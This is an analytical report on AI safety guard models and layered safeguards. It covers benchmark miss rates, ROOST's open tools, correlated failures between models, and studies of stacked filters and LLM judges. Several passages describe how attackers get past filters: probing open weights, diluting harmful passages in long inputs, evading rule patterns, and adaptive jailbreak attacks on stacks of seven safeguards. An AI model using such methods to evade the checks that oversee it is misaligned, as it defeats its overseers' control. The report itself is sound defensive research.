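The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse in a May 2026 benchmark. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75.1% of the unsafe texts, more than any other model except a small hate-speech detector.

Two other groups got better results with the model. *SafePro* (2026) tested it on harmful tasks for AI agents that do professional work, using a policy written to match the test. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared it with a competing filter from their own company, Reflection, and set each filter to block at most 5% of harmless texts.

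| Test of the smaller version | Harmful texts in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues: StrongREJECT (forbidden requests) | 154 | 83.1% |
| Harsh and colleagues: HarmBench (harmful requests) | 103 | 80.6% |
| Harsh and colleagues: BeaverTails (texts labelled by people) | 11,553 | 36.3% |
| Harsh and colleagues: RealToxicityPrompts (ordinary text with automatic labels) | 31,583 | 20.2% |
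| *SafePro*: tasks for professional agents | – | 50.5% |
| Ovalle and colleagues: users' requests | 1,479 | 66.1% |
| Ovalle and colleagues: assistants' replies | 1,040 | 35.4% |

The 75.1% comes mostly from RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied nearly three quarters of the unsafe texts in that benchmark. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if its automatic toxicity score exceeded 0.5. That score averaged the toxicity of a passage's opening and its continuation, but the researchers describe their test as covering only prompts, so some labels may partly reflect text that the filters weren't given. Borderline labels can't explain the whole figure, because when the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.7, the model still caught only about 27% of the remaining unsafe texts from this source, judging from their totals.

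The benchmark also ranked filters by the share of unsafe texts they caught, which rewards filters that block a lot. The winner, a version of Qwen3Guard, caught 84%, but its other scores imply that it also blocked about 46% of the harmless texts, compared with about 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Ovalle and colleagues found that, with false alarms limited to 5%, gpt-oss-safeguard caught more harmful requests than a larger Qwen3Guard (66.1% against 45.2%) but far fewer harmful replies (35.4% against 65.6%).

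Results also depend on the policy. Harsh and colleagues wrote their policy around eight broad categories, such as threats and profanity. *SafePro* used a closely matched policy, with which gpt-oss-safeguard caught 50.5% of the harmful tasks, while Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed policy, caught 10.9%. A written policy seems most useful when the harm falls outside a standard filter's categories.

Deployers have less control over the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues found that reasoning models' scores often cluster near 0 or 1, so a small reduction in false alarms can also eliminate many correct verdicts. When they lowered the limit on false alarms from 10% to 5%, the share of harmful replies that gpt-oss-safeguard caught fell from 67.4% to 35.4%. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote an average of 1,758 tokens (pieces of words) per verdict, compared with one for Shieldstral.

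### ROOST and its tools

OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that publishes free safety software. ROOST launched in Paris in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025).

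One of its main tools is Osprey, a rules engine that Discord developed and donated. A platform sends events such as logins and posts to Osprey, which checks each one against rules that the platform's staff write. In December 2025, Discord was using it to check about 400 million actions a day against 2,288 rules, according to Miller and Ayu's *Osprey*.

The social network Bluesky also uses Osprey. *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, which Chang wrote for ROOST, reports that Osprey processes more than 45 million events there and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions a day. Bluesky's analysts used to need an engineer to add each rule. Now they write rules themselves, and the number of new rules has risen from 13 to 22 a month. These figures don't show how many of the enforcement actions were correct.

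ROOST's other main tool, Coop, gives moderators a place to review flagged posts and report child abuse material. ROOST bought Coop's code from a startup in July 2025 and spent months adapting it so organisations could run it themselves, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026).

The best argument for shared safety tools is that small platforms otherwise have little protection, and some may have no safety tool at all. Kyodo, a messaging service with a small team, runs Coop for $260 a month. In its first two weeks using Coop, Kyodo found 19 threats to children that it would otherwise have missed, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026).

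Sharing also saves larger companies from duplicating each other's work. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer and the chair of ROOST's board, said that Discord had to build safety tools that Snap, Reddit and others had already built for themselves (quoted in Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025)).

ROOST's third argument is that outsiders can examine an open tool. ROOST argues in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that "closed systems concentrate risk". But open systems can also concentrate risk if everyone uses the same one.

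### Whether different policies create real variety

Platforms that use Osprey share an engine but have different rules. A spammer who learns to evade Bluesky's rules has learned little about Discord's, although a bug in the engine could affect both.

All users of gpt-oss-safeguard share the same model weights, which interpret each company's policy. The model may miss harmful content because the policy omits a kind of harm or defines it badly, or because the model doesn't recognise a slang term or a veiled threat. A company can fix an omission by rewriting its policy, but it can explain a slang term there only if someone at the company knows it.

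Suppose the model misreads 4% of harmful texts whatever the policy, and each company's policy independently lets through 6% of the rest. Each company then misses 9.8% of harmful texts.

| | Missed by one company | Missed by both of two companies | Missed by all of ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same policy | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Same model, different policies | 9.8% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
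| Unrelated models and policies | 9.8% | 1.0% | Almost 0% |

Using different policies removes more than half of the misses that all ten companies share. The remaining 4% still gets past all of them, however many companies write their own policies. An attacker would most like to find these texts.

The true proportions could be much better or worse. Researchers could measure them by giving one model many companies' policies and counting the harmful texts that get past every policy. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) proposed the reverse for a workshop in October 2026, running one set of rules through several models to see where the models disagreed. That test would help people choose a model but would show little about how much variety a policy adds.

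Companies may also end up with the same policies. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies on six risks to teenagers, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt them and warns that they are only a starting point (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, describes ROOST's software as "tools for your rules", but she has also welcomed the Christchurch Call Foundation's policies on terrorism for platforms to use with the software (Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*).

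An expert's policy is probably better than one a two-person startup writes in an afternoon, so sharing it should lower the average miss rate. Sharing the policy also moves such startups to the top row of the table.

### Whether openness helps attackers more

People who protect online platforms have traditionally kept their methods secret. In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, a talk for ROOST, Blaede and Bertucio called openness "taboo" in the field because people fear that bad actors will learn to get around the protections.

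Bertucio answers in *Open by Design* that ROOST's code does not reveal the signals or decision rules of any particular platform. This is a good answer for Osprey, since Discord published the engine but kept its full set of rules private, but a weaker one for gpt-oss-safeguard, where the public weights determine much of the outcome. As with Prompt Guard, an attacker can practise on an exact copy without anyone noticing. The attacker has to guess the company's policy, but can start from the published policies, and the copy's written reasoning may show why it flagged a text.

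The usual argument for openness comes from computer security. Platformer points to OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts data in transit, and argues that when many people can read security software, they find and fix its flaws sooner. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, largely agrees but warns that a few developers may be responsible for a component that a huge number of products use. Khan's example is Log4j, a free logging library with a serious flaw that became public in 2021. Anyone could read the code, but that did not ensure that someone would find the flaw in time.

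Reading helps even less with a guard model like gpt-oss-safeguard, because nobody can find the harmful content it misses by looking at its 21 billion parameters, so outsiders have to test it. Openness has already helped here, since outside testing suggested that the model may catch only about a third of harmful replies at a 5% false alarm rate, which OpenAI's report didn't indicate. Researchers can test a hosted filter in a similar way if the supplier lets them, but they can't be sure that customers will still have the same version a month later.

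ROOST promises that gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This protects users if OpenAI loses interest in the project, but it also prevents OpenAI from recalling a faulty version.

Openness probably favours defenders when the flaw is in ordinary code, because they can read and patch it. When the flaw is a type of harmful content that the model consistently misses, openness may well favour a determined attacker, who needs to find only one such gap, while defenders have to find many and then persuade every deployer to update.

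### Secret filters and dependence on one supplier

Attackers can also probe a secret filter on a supplier's servers, but this is slower and more visible than practising on a private copy. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 attempts to find a message that passes, and the supplier closes any account after 50 blocked messages. The attacker would need about 200 accounts, and the supplier would have thousands of suspicious messages to learn from.

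But the customers depend on the supplier staying in business and wanting to serve them. Smyte was a hosted service that checked other companies' content for spam and abuse. According to Platformer, Twitter bought it in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. Discord was one of them and had to build its own tools from scratch, which helps explain Smith's enthusiasm for ROOST. A company with its own copy of an open filter can't be cut off this way.

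OpenAI uses both approaches. It published gpt-oss-safeguard but kept the more accurate Safety Reasoner private, and it says its teen policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal ones. In November 2026 it released a free classifier for child abuse material, but only to organisations that apply and show they can review and report what it finds, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Blaede and Bertucio's talk had listed lengthy approval processes among the field's problems, but this restriction seems reasonable because an offender with a private copy could check which images the classifier would miss.

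A company can also combine the approaches by relying on a hosted filter and keeping an open one with a private policy as backup.

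## Whether AI models from different makers make the same mistakes

A company that doesn't want to depend on one supplier's filter can add a second from another maker. How much this helps depends on how often both filters miss the same texts. Some designers of aircraft and railway controls faced a similar question in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write their own versions of the same program so that one team's mistake would show up as a disagreement between the versions.

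### Twenty-seven programs for one task

This approach assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, which had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 resulting programs on one million new tests and compared their answers with those of an older, heavily tested program.

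Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. One Virginia program failed 323 of a million tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those same tests. The Irvine program failed only 936 tests in total, so chance would have produced less than one shared failure on average.

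About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way to do this is to check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Some supporters of the approach criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had acknowledged the experiment's limits in the original paper. It covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

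The experiment also supports diversity more than its reputation suggests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three programs deciding by majority were, on average, an order of magnitude more reliable than single programs. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 702 tests in a million, while at least two members of an average trio failed together on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been about one, so a designer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the trio's reliability.

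### Why hard inputs are enough

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common. Littlewood and colleagues explain this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Each input *x* has a difficulty, θ(*x*), which is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work independently, the probability that both their programs fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

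(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value expected if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Their version replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In theory, two programs can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

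The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful texts. In the last two rows of the table, each filter misses 41% of the tenth of these texts that are hardest for it and 1% of the rest.

| | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| All texts are equally hard | 5% | 0.25% |
| The same tenth is hard for both filters | 5% | 1.69% |
| A different tenth is hard for each filter | 5% | 0.09% |

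A company that looked only at the two miss rates could not tell these cases apart, although nearly 19 times as many harmful texts get through in the second row as in the third.

### Wrong answers that language models share

Language models probably have more in common than the students did, because their makers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It used the published answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes many commercial models.

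Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Counting agreement on all questions would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. They then estimated how this rate of shared wrong answers varied with the models' makers, designs and accuracy.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
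|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Increase if both models have the same maker | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same architecture | 7.6 points | – |
| Increase if both are well above average in accuracy (by one standard deviation) | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Models from different makers agreed only slightly less than models from the same maker. On Helm, very accurate models agreed more than average ones, and this difference was about six times as large as the difference between makers. A company that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

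Models sold under different brands may also be more alike than they seem. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

In a simulation of hiring, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would reject, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

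The multiple-choice results have a similar problem. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may choose those more often. An error in the answer key would also make models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which compares agreement on all questions with the agreement that chance would produce. In its simplest form, it is

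(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two filters are each right on 90% of texts and their errors are independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, the score is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Both filters are then wrong on 5.5% of texts, more than five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The full version, called CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

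Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study did not establish why their errors converge.

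In the same study, nine LLM judges marked other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One of Qwen's larger models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. The link between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked.

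This supports the earlier worry about using the main model as its own judge, and extends it to judges from the same family. But the judges decided whether answers were correct, and a model may well be better at recognising a harmful reply than a factual mistake it would make itself.

### Predicting shared mistakes from writing

In September 2026, Tieman and Markou tried to predict which models would fail together by comparing how they write (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*). They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They then compressed two models' responses, separately and then joined together. If joining them saves a lot of space, the responses share many patterns. To make sure the result did not just reflect the length of the responses or the characters in them, they repeated the test with the characters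 shuffled and removed whatever the shuffled versions could predict.

They compared this measure with how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so they used the other 36 models to estimate how often a pair would choose the same wrong answer by chance.

Models whose writing differed more from each other's shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The link was weak, with an average correlation of −0.216 after controls for accuracy and the meaning of the responses, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the researchers controlled for the new measure of writing differences.

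Even a weak signal was useful for choosing groups of models. Tieman and Markou selected groups of five for diversity, and the groups' majority votes gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable groups. The method needs no labelled test questions, but it works only on models that write text. It would not suit Prompt Guard, which returns only labels and so leaves little to compress.

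### The ancestry of guard models

These studies used questions about knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show how often guard models miss the same harmful texts. Kim and colleagues' measure, how often two models agree when both are wrong, would not work for guard models with two labels. If two such models are both wrong about a text, they must have given it the same label, so the result would always be 100%. The simple form of Goel and colleagues' measure does work with two labels.

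A direct test has to count the harmful texts that get past both filters, and that count needs careful interpretation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of seven defences, lists the difficulty of the cases and a shared grader among the possible reasons why defences fail on the same cases. Wrong labels can also distort the count by marking correct answers as errors. In *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model, a manual check found that a substantial share of the model's apparent errors came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels.

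Without such a test, a buyer can at least look at how the models were made. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share, including training data, an ancestor model and the tools around them. Choosing a different vendor avoids sharing the vendor's own training methods but only some of the ancestry, and the training data typically still overlaps.

NVIDIA, for example, built its safety guard by adding a small set of trained parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025). NVIDIA's published settings imply about 3.4 million added parameters, or 0.04% of the model's 8 billion. Some of the training texts came from Mistral AI's Mixtral models, and a large Qwen model labelled them. A company that added Qwen3Guard as a second check would therefore have two filters developed with the help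 of Qwen models.

Many other guard models are built from the same model families. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) lists the base models of 13 guard models. Five are based on Meta's Llama models, four on Qwen models and two on Google's Gemma. A company could run Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's guard and GuardReasoner, which come from three different publishers, and all three would be based on Llama 3.1 8B.

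Models with a common ancestor are more likely to behave similarly, but their ancestry alone doesn't show how similar they are. *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes one case of close resemblance, between the outputs of NVIDIA's first Aegis guard and those of Llama Guard, the model NVIDIA made it from.

Unrelated guard models can also have the same weak areas, as the difficulty model predicts. The guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested were much better at some categories than others. On rules for Instagram, the guardrails' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for people misrepresenting their identity. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were harmful, and its maximum is 1.) A few of the guardrails may have handled misrepresentation well despite the low average, but a company that picked two at random would probably get two that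 were weak on it.

### Different failures on long inputs

The best evidence that guard models fail in different ways comes from experiments Chen and colleagues published in August 2026. They placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 guardrails, counting two Qwen models twice, once at a strict setting and once at a loose one.

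All 15 models caught less as the texts got longer. The average fall was 50 percentage points, but the size of the fall varied a lot between models. Chen and colleagues described four groups of models that failed in different ways and a fifth that held up fairly well. The groups overlap, and some models are in none of them.

| Guard model | Base model | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 32,768 words | Group |
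|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 0.1% | Total collapse; unreadable verdicts |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 9B | 41.5% | 0.0% | Total collapse |
| NVIDIA's guard, version 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 16.9% | Unreadable verdicts |
| GuardReasoner | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 44.5% | Depends on the passage's position |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 32.4% | Depends on the passage's position |
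| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | Qwen3 8B | 84.6% | 18.4% | Uneven between requests and replies |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | gpt-oss-20b | 83.7% | 68.9% | Fairly robust |

WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard performed about equally well on short texts, but on the longest ones WildGuard caught almost nothing, while gpt-oss-safeguard still caught more than two thirds. This is a good reason for a company that checks long documents to choose a second filter with a different design.

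Ancestry did not determine how a model failed. The three descendants of Llama 3.1 8B in the table behaved differently from one another, as did the two descendants of Qwen3 8B, so retraining can change a great deal about how a model fails. But it did not replace the way the base model picked out harmful passages. Chen and colleagues compared six guard models with their base models by ranking their attention heads, the parts of a model that control which words influence its output, by how much weight each put on the harmful passage. In the longest texts, the correlation between the guard and base rankings ranged from 0.75 to 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Training had mostly strengthened heads that already picked out such passages.

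Models that fail in different ways can still miss the same texts. At the longest length, NVIDIA's guard missed 83.1% of the harmful texts and GuardReasoner missed 55.5%. These add up to 138.6%, so at least 38.6% of the texts must have got past both. gpt-oss-safeguard missed 31.1%, and adding WildGuard would have caught almost none of those, because WildGuard missed nearly everything.

The failures also had a common cause. The harmful passage made up only a small part of each long text, and this mattered more than the length itself. When the researchers filled the long texts with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless material, the share caught fell by only 18 points. Splitting long texts into short pieces and blocking the whole text if any piece looked unsafe increased six guard models' scores by an average of 22 points across five tests. It also raised the false alarm rate on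 the main test from about 17% to 29%.

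## Whether stacked safeguards fail together

A company that adds a second safeguard hopes it will catch most of what the first one misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed on the same occasions, they would all fail 10% of the time, and nine of the ten would be useless.

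Attackers still often get past the safeguards on AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it is hard to tell how much each safeguard contributes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers of safeguards "and nobody says what a layer is worth". Whether the protections around AI agents fail independently enough was still a key unanswered question in November 2026, according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*. Two studies from August and October 2026 give partial answers.

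### How two miss rates combine

Suppose two safeguards miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful cases, and a harmful case gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

joint miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *r* is the correlation of their misses. If the misses are independent, *r* is 0 and the miss rates simply multiply. If the safeguards have equal miss rates and always miss the same cases, *r* is 1 and the second safeguard adds nothing.

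A company that multiplies two filters' miss rates can overestimate the pair's protection even when their misses are only weakly correlated, and the relative error grows as the filters improve. For the earlier pair of filters that each miss 5% of harmful texts, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 0.73%. For two filters that each miss 1%, the same correlation raises it about elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%.

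A test of 100 harmful texts is too small to reveal the mistake, because a company would expect fewer than one joint miss whether the rate is 0.25% or 0.73%.

### Two judges, or a judge and a rule layer

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Yang measured how often different safeguards missed the same actions that an AI agent should not take. These safeguards check each action, such as running a command that deletes a database, before the agent takes it. The test set contained 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Yang compared a rule layer of 174 text patterns with four LLM judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

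| | Two judges (Claude Haiku and Claude Opus) | Rule layer and one judge (Claude Opus) |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates alone | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint misses expected if independent | 6 of 560 (1.1%) | 8 of 560 (1.4%) |
| Joint misses observed | 29 of 560 (5.2%) | 7 of 560 (1.3%) |
| Correlation of misses | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.32 | 2.06 |

Opus missed 59 harmful actions, and Haiku caught 30 of them. A filter whose misses were independent of Opus's could have missed 49% of all harmful actions and still caught as many of the 59 as Haiku did. The rule layer caught 52, even though it missed more harmful actions overall than Haiku did. This supports Dung and Mai's argument that a less reliable protection can be the better addition if it fails in different circumstances.

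The last row of the table uses a measure that Yang introduced for this purpose. It gives the number of independent safeguards, each with the pair's typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real pair did. The formula is

ln(joint miss) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two safeguards is √(*p*₁*p*₂). For the two judges, *g* is 0.105, and ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) is 1.32. A company running both would pay for two judges and get the protection of about one and a third. For the rule layer and Opus, *g* is 0.119, and ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) is 2.06. The result is slightly above 2 because the pair shared seven misses when chance predicted about eight, a difference too small to mean anything.

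Using a second judge from another company made little difference. Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek on two of the test set's three collections. Pairing it with each of the other judges gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.43 layers, much like pairing two Anthropic judges. This agrees with the earlier finding that general models from different makers share many errors.

The results depend on what counts as a miss. A safeguard could allow an action, block it, or send it to a person for review, and the table counts review as a catch. OpenAI's judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if reviewers stopped all 47, but 9.8% if nobody reviewed them and they went ahead, which would make it about as good as the other judges.

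If a referral to reviewers counts as a miss, all four judges together let through 19 harmful actions, while the rule layer paired with any one judge lets through 7 to 14. If reviewers stop everything they receive, the four judges let through only 5, and three of the four pairs that include the rule layer let through more. A company with no reviewers therefore has a much stronger reason to add rules.

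### Why a more accurate layer may add nothing

Companies usually compare safeguards by testing each one alone. Yang's results show that these tests can predict very poorly what a safeguard will add to a stack.

Yang added a set of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. Yang then took every stack of three judges and looked at the harmful actions that got past all three. The original rule layer caught between 17 and 28 of these, depending on the judges, and the improved layer caught exactly the same ones. Nearly all the improved layer's new catches were in one of the collections, and all four judges had already caught those.

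A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, but for each set of three judges, it caught two or three that the set had missed. The fourth judge was far more accurate than the list, yet adding it instead caught between zero and 13 of the missed actions.

A company choosing a second safeguard should therefore test it on the harmful cases its current safeguard misses. The test requires only a record of those cases.

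### How far the result for rules extends

The test set favoured the rule layer, because Yang had developed the layer in an earlier project, tuned it on one of the collections, and added rules when cases in another exposed gaps. The layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of those two collections but 52.9% in the third, which covered cloud services, databases and similar subjects. If the layer's misses in the third collection were independent of a judge's, it would still catch nearly half of the harmful actions the judge missed, about the same share as Haiku caught of those Opus missed.

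Yang also tested 558 risky pieces of code from another team's collection. If referrals count as misses, the rule layer missed 77% of them and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The overlap between the rule layer's misses and each judge's was about halfway between independence and complete overlap, while the judges' misses overlapped much more with one another. Rules and judges may therefore miss largely different things on familiar material but share more misses when the material is hard for all of them.

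The main results also don't prove that rules and judges are independent. Yang set limits in advance for how close to independence the pairs had to be, and the tests did not show that they were within those limits. For the rule layer and Opus, plausible values range from 1.72 to 2.48 layers, and seven joint misses are too few to narrow that range.

In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and in 36 of those the only sign was an entry in the log of each call. Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of all three Anthropic judges and got similar results, with pairs of judges worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers and pairs with rules worth 1.88 to 2.18 when referrals counted as misses. The individual judges' miss rates changed more.

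The largest limitation is that nobody was trying to get past the safeguards. The actions were not revised after the rules or judges caught some of them. An attacker who can read a rule layer's patterns can look for an action that matches none of them. If the attacker always evaded the rules and the judge's performance stayed the same, the stack would stop only what the judge catches, and the number of harmful actions getting through in Yang's test would rise from 7 to 59.

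### Seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed published in August 2026, did use an adaptive attacker. The researchers put seven safeguards around an open model and tried to make it answer 100 harmful requests, using two families of attack. The safeguards were:

- two statistical filters that look for unusual text
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity
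- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- an added instruction that encourages the main model to refuse harmful requests
- a procedure that gives the main model several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of its responses

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that earlier discussions confused three different quantities, which they measured separately. These are their results for the first attack family:

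| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do two safeguards fail on the same harmful requests? | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which requests succeed | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs without the guard model |
| Do two safeguards fail on the same input? | Give both safeguards the same 800 attack prompts | Correlations from 0.02 to 1.00 |
| How often does an attacker beat the whole stack? | Attack the assembled stack | 57.3% of attempts with six safeguards, 2.3% with the guard model added |

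The correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards don't clearly show that they share serious weaknesses, because no pair clearly exceeded the correlation measured with no safeguard at all. When the researchers ran the attack three times on the main model alone, the requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the others, with an average correlation of 0.62. The highest correlation for any pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above this average, while the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

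The safeguards were still far from independent. Much of their shared failure came from the requests, because the main model answers some harmful requests more readily than others. Controlling for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Similarly, separately written programs in the 1980s failed together because some inputs were harder than others. With safeguards, the hard inputs are partly the requests that the main model answers readily.

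The reason safeguards fail together affects what a company should do about the harmful answers that get through, though not how many there are. If two filters miss the same requests because of a quirk they share, replacing one should help. If the main model answers those requests too readily, retraining it may help more than adding another filter.

In the test with shared inputs, two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 prompts and left the model's responses unchanged, so their results had a correlation of 1.00 with each other and with those of the unprotected model. Two more had almost no effect, while the guard model blocked 786 prompts. Correlation alone can't show whether two safeguards share a weakness or both do nothing, so the researchers recommend always including the unprotected model in the comparison.

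### Testing the parts and testing the stack

Testing safeguards separately can overstate how much protection they provide together. When the researchers separately attacked the six safeguards other than the guard model, 47.3% of requests got past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57.3% succeeded. The best of the six let through 64.7% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, compared with the 17.4 points that the separate tests had suggested.

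The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but some of it probably comes from chance in the attack. To count towards the 47.3%, a request had to succeed in six separate runs, while the assembled stack faced only one run at a time. Against the unprotected model, each run succeeded about 74% of the time, and the correlation between runs was 0.62. By the formula for joint misses, two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, even with no safeguards. Requiring six successes would lower the estimate further, so it would be too optimistic even if the safeguards didn't interact.

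Adding safeguards also did little in the other combinations. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled did better than its stronger member alone. The full stack of seven let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The guard model looked much weaker against the second attack family, which got through it 19% of the time while trying only about a thirtieth as many inputs. The added instruction worked better against the second family, where 7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 22% when the model had no protection. It did nothing useful against the first family, where 75% succeeded. The smaller number of tries explains some of the low success rates, but not why the guard model did worse against the second family than the first.

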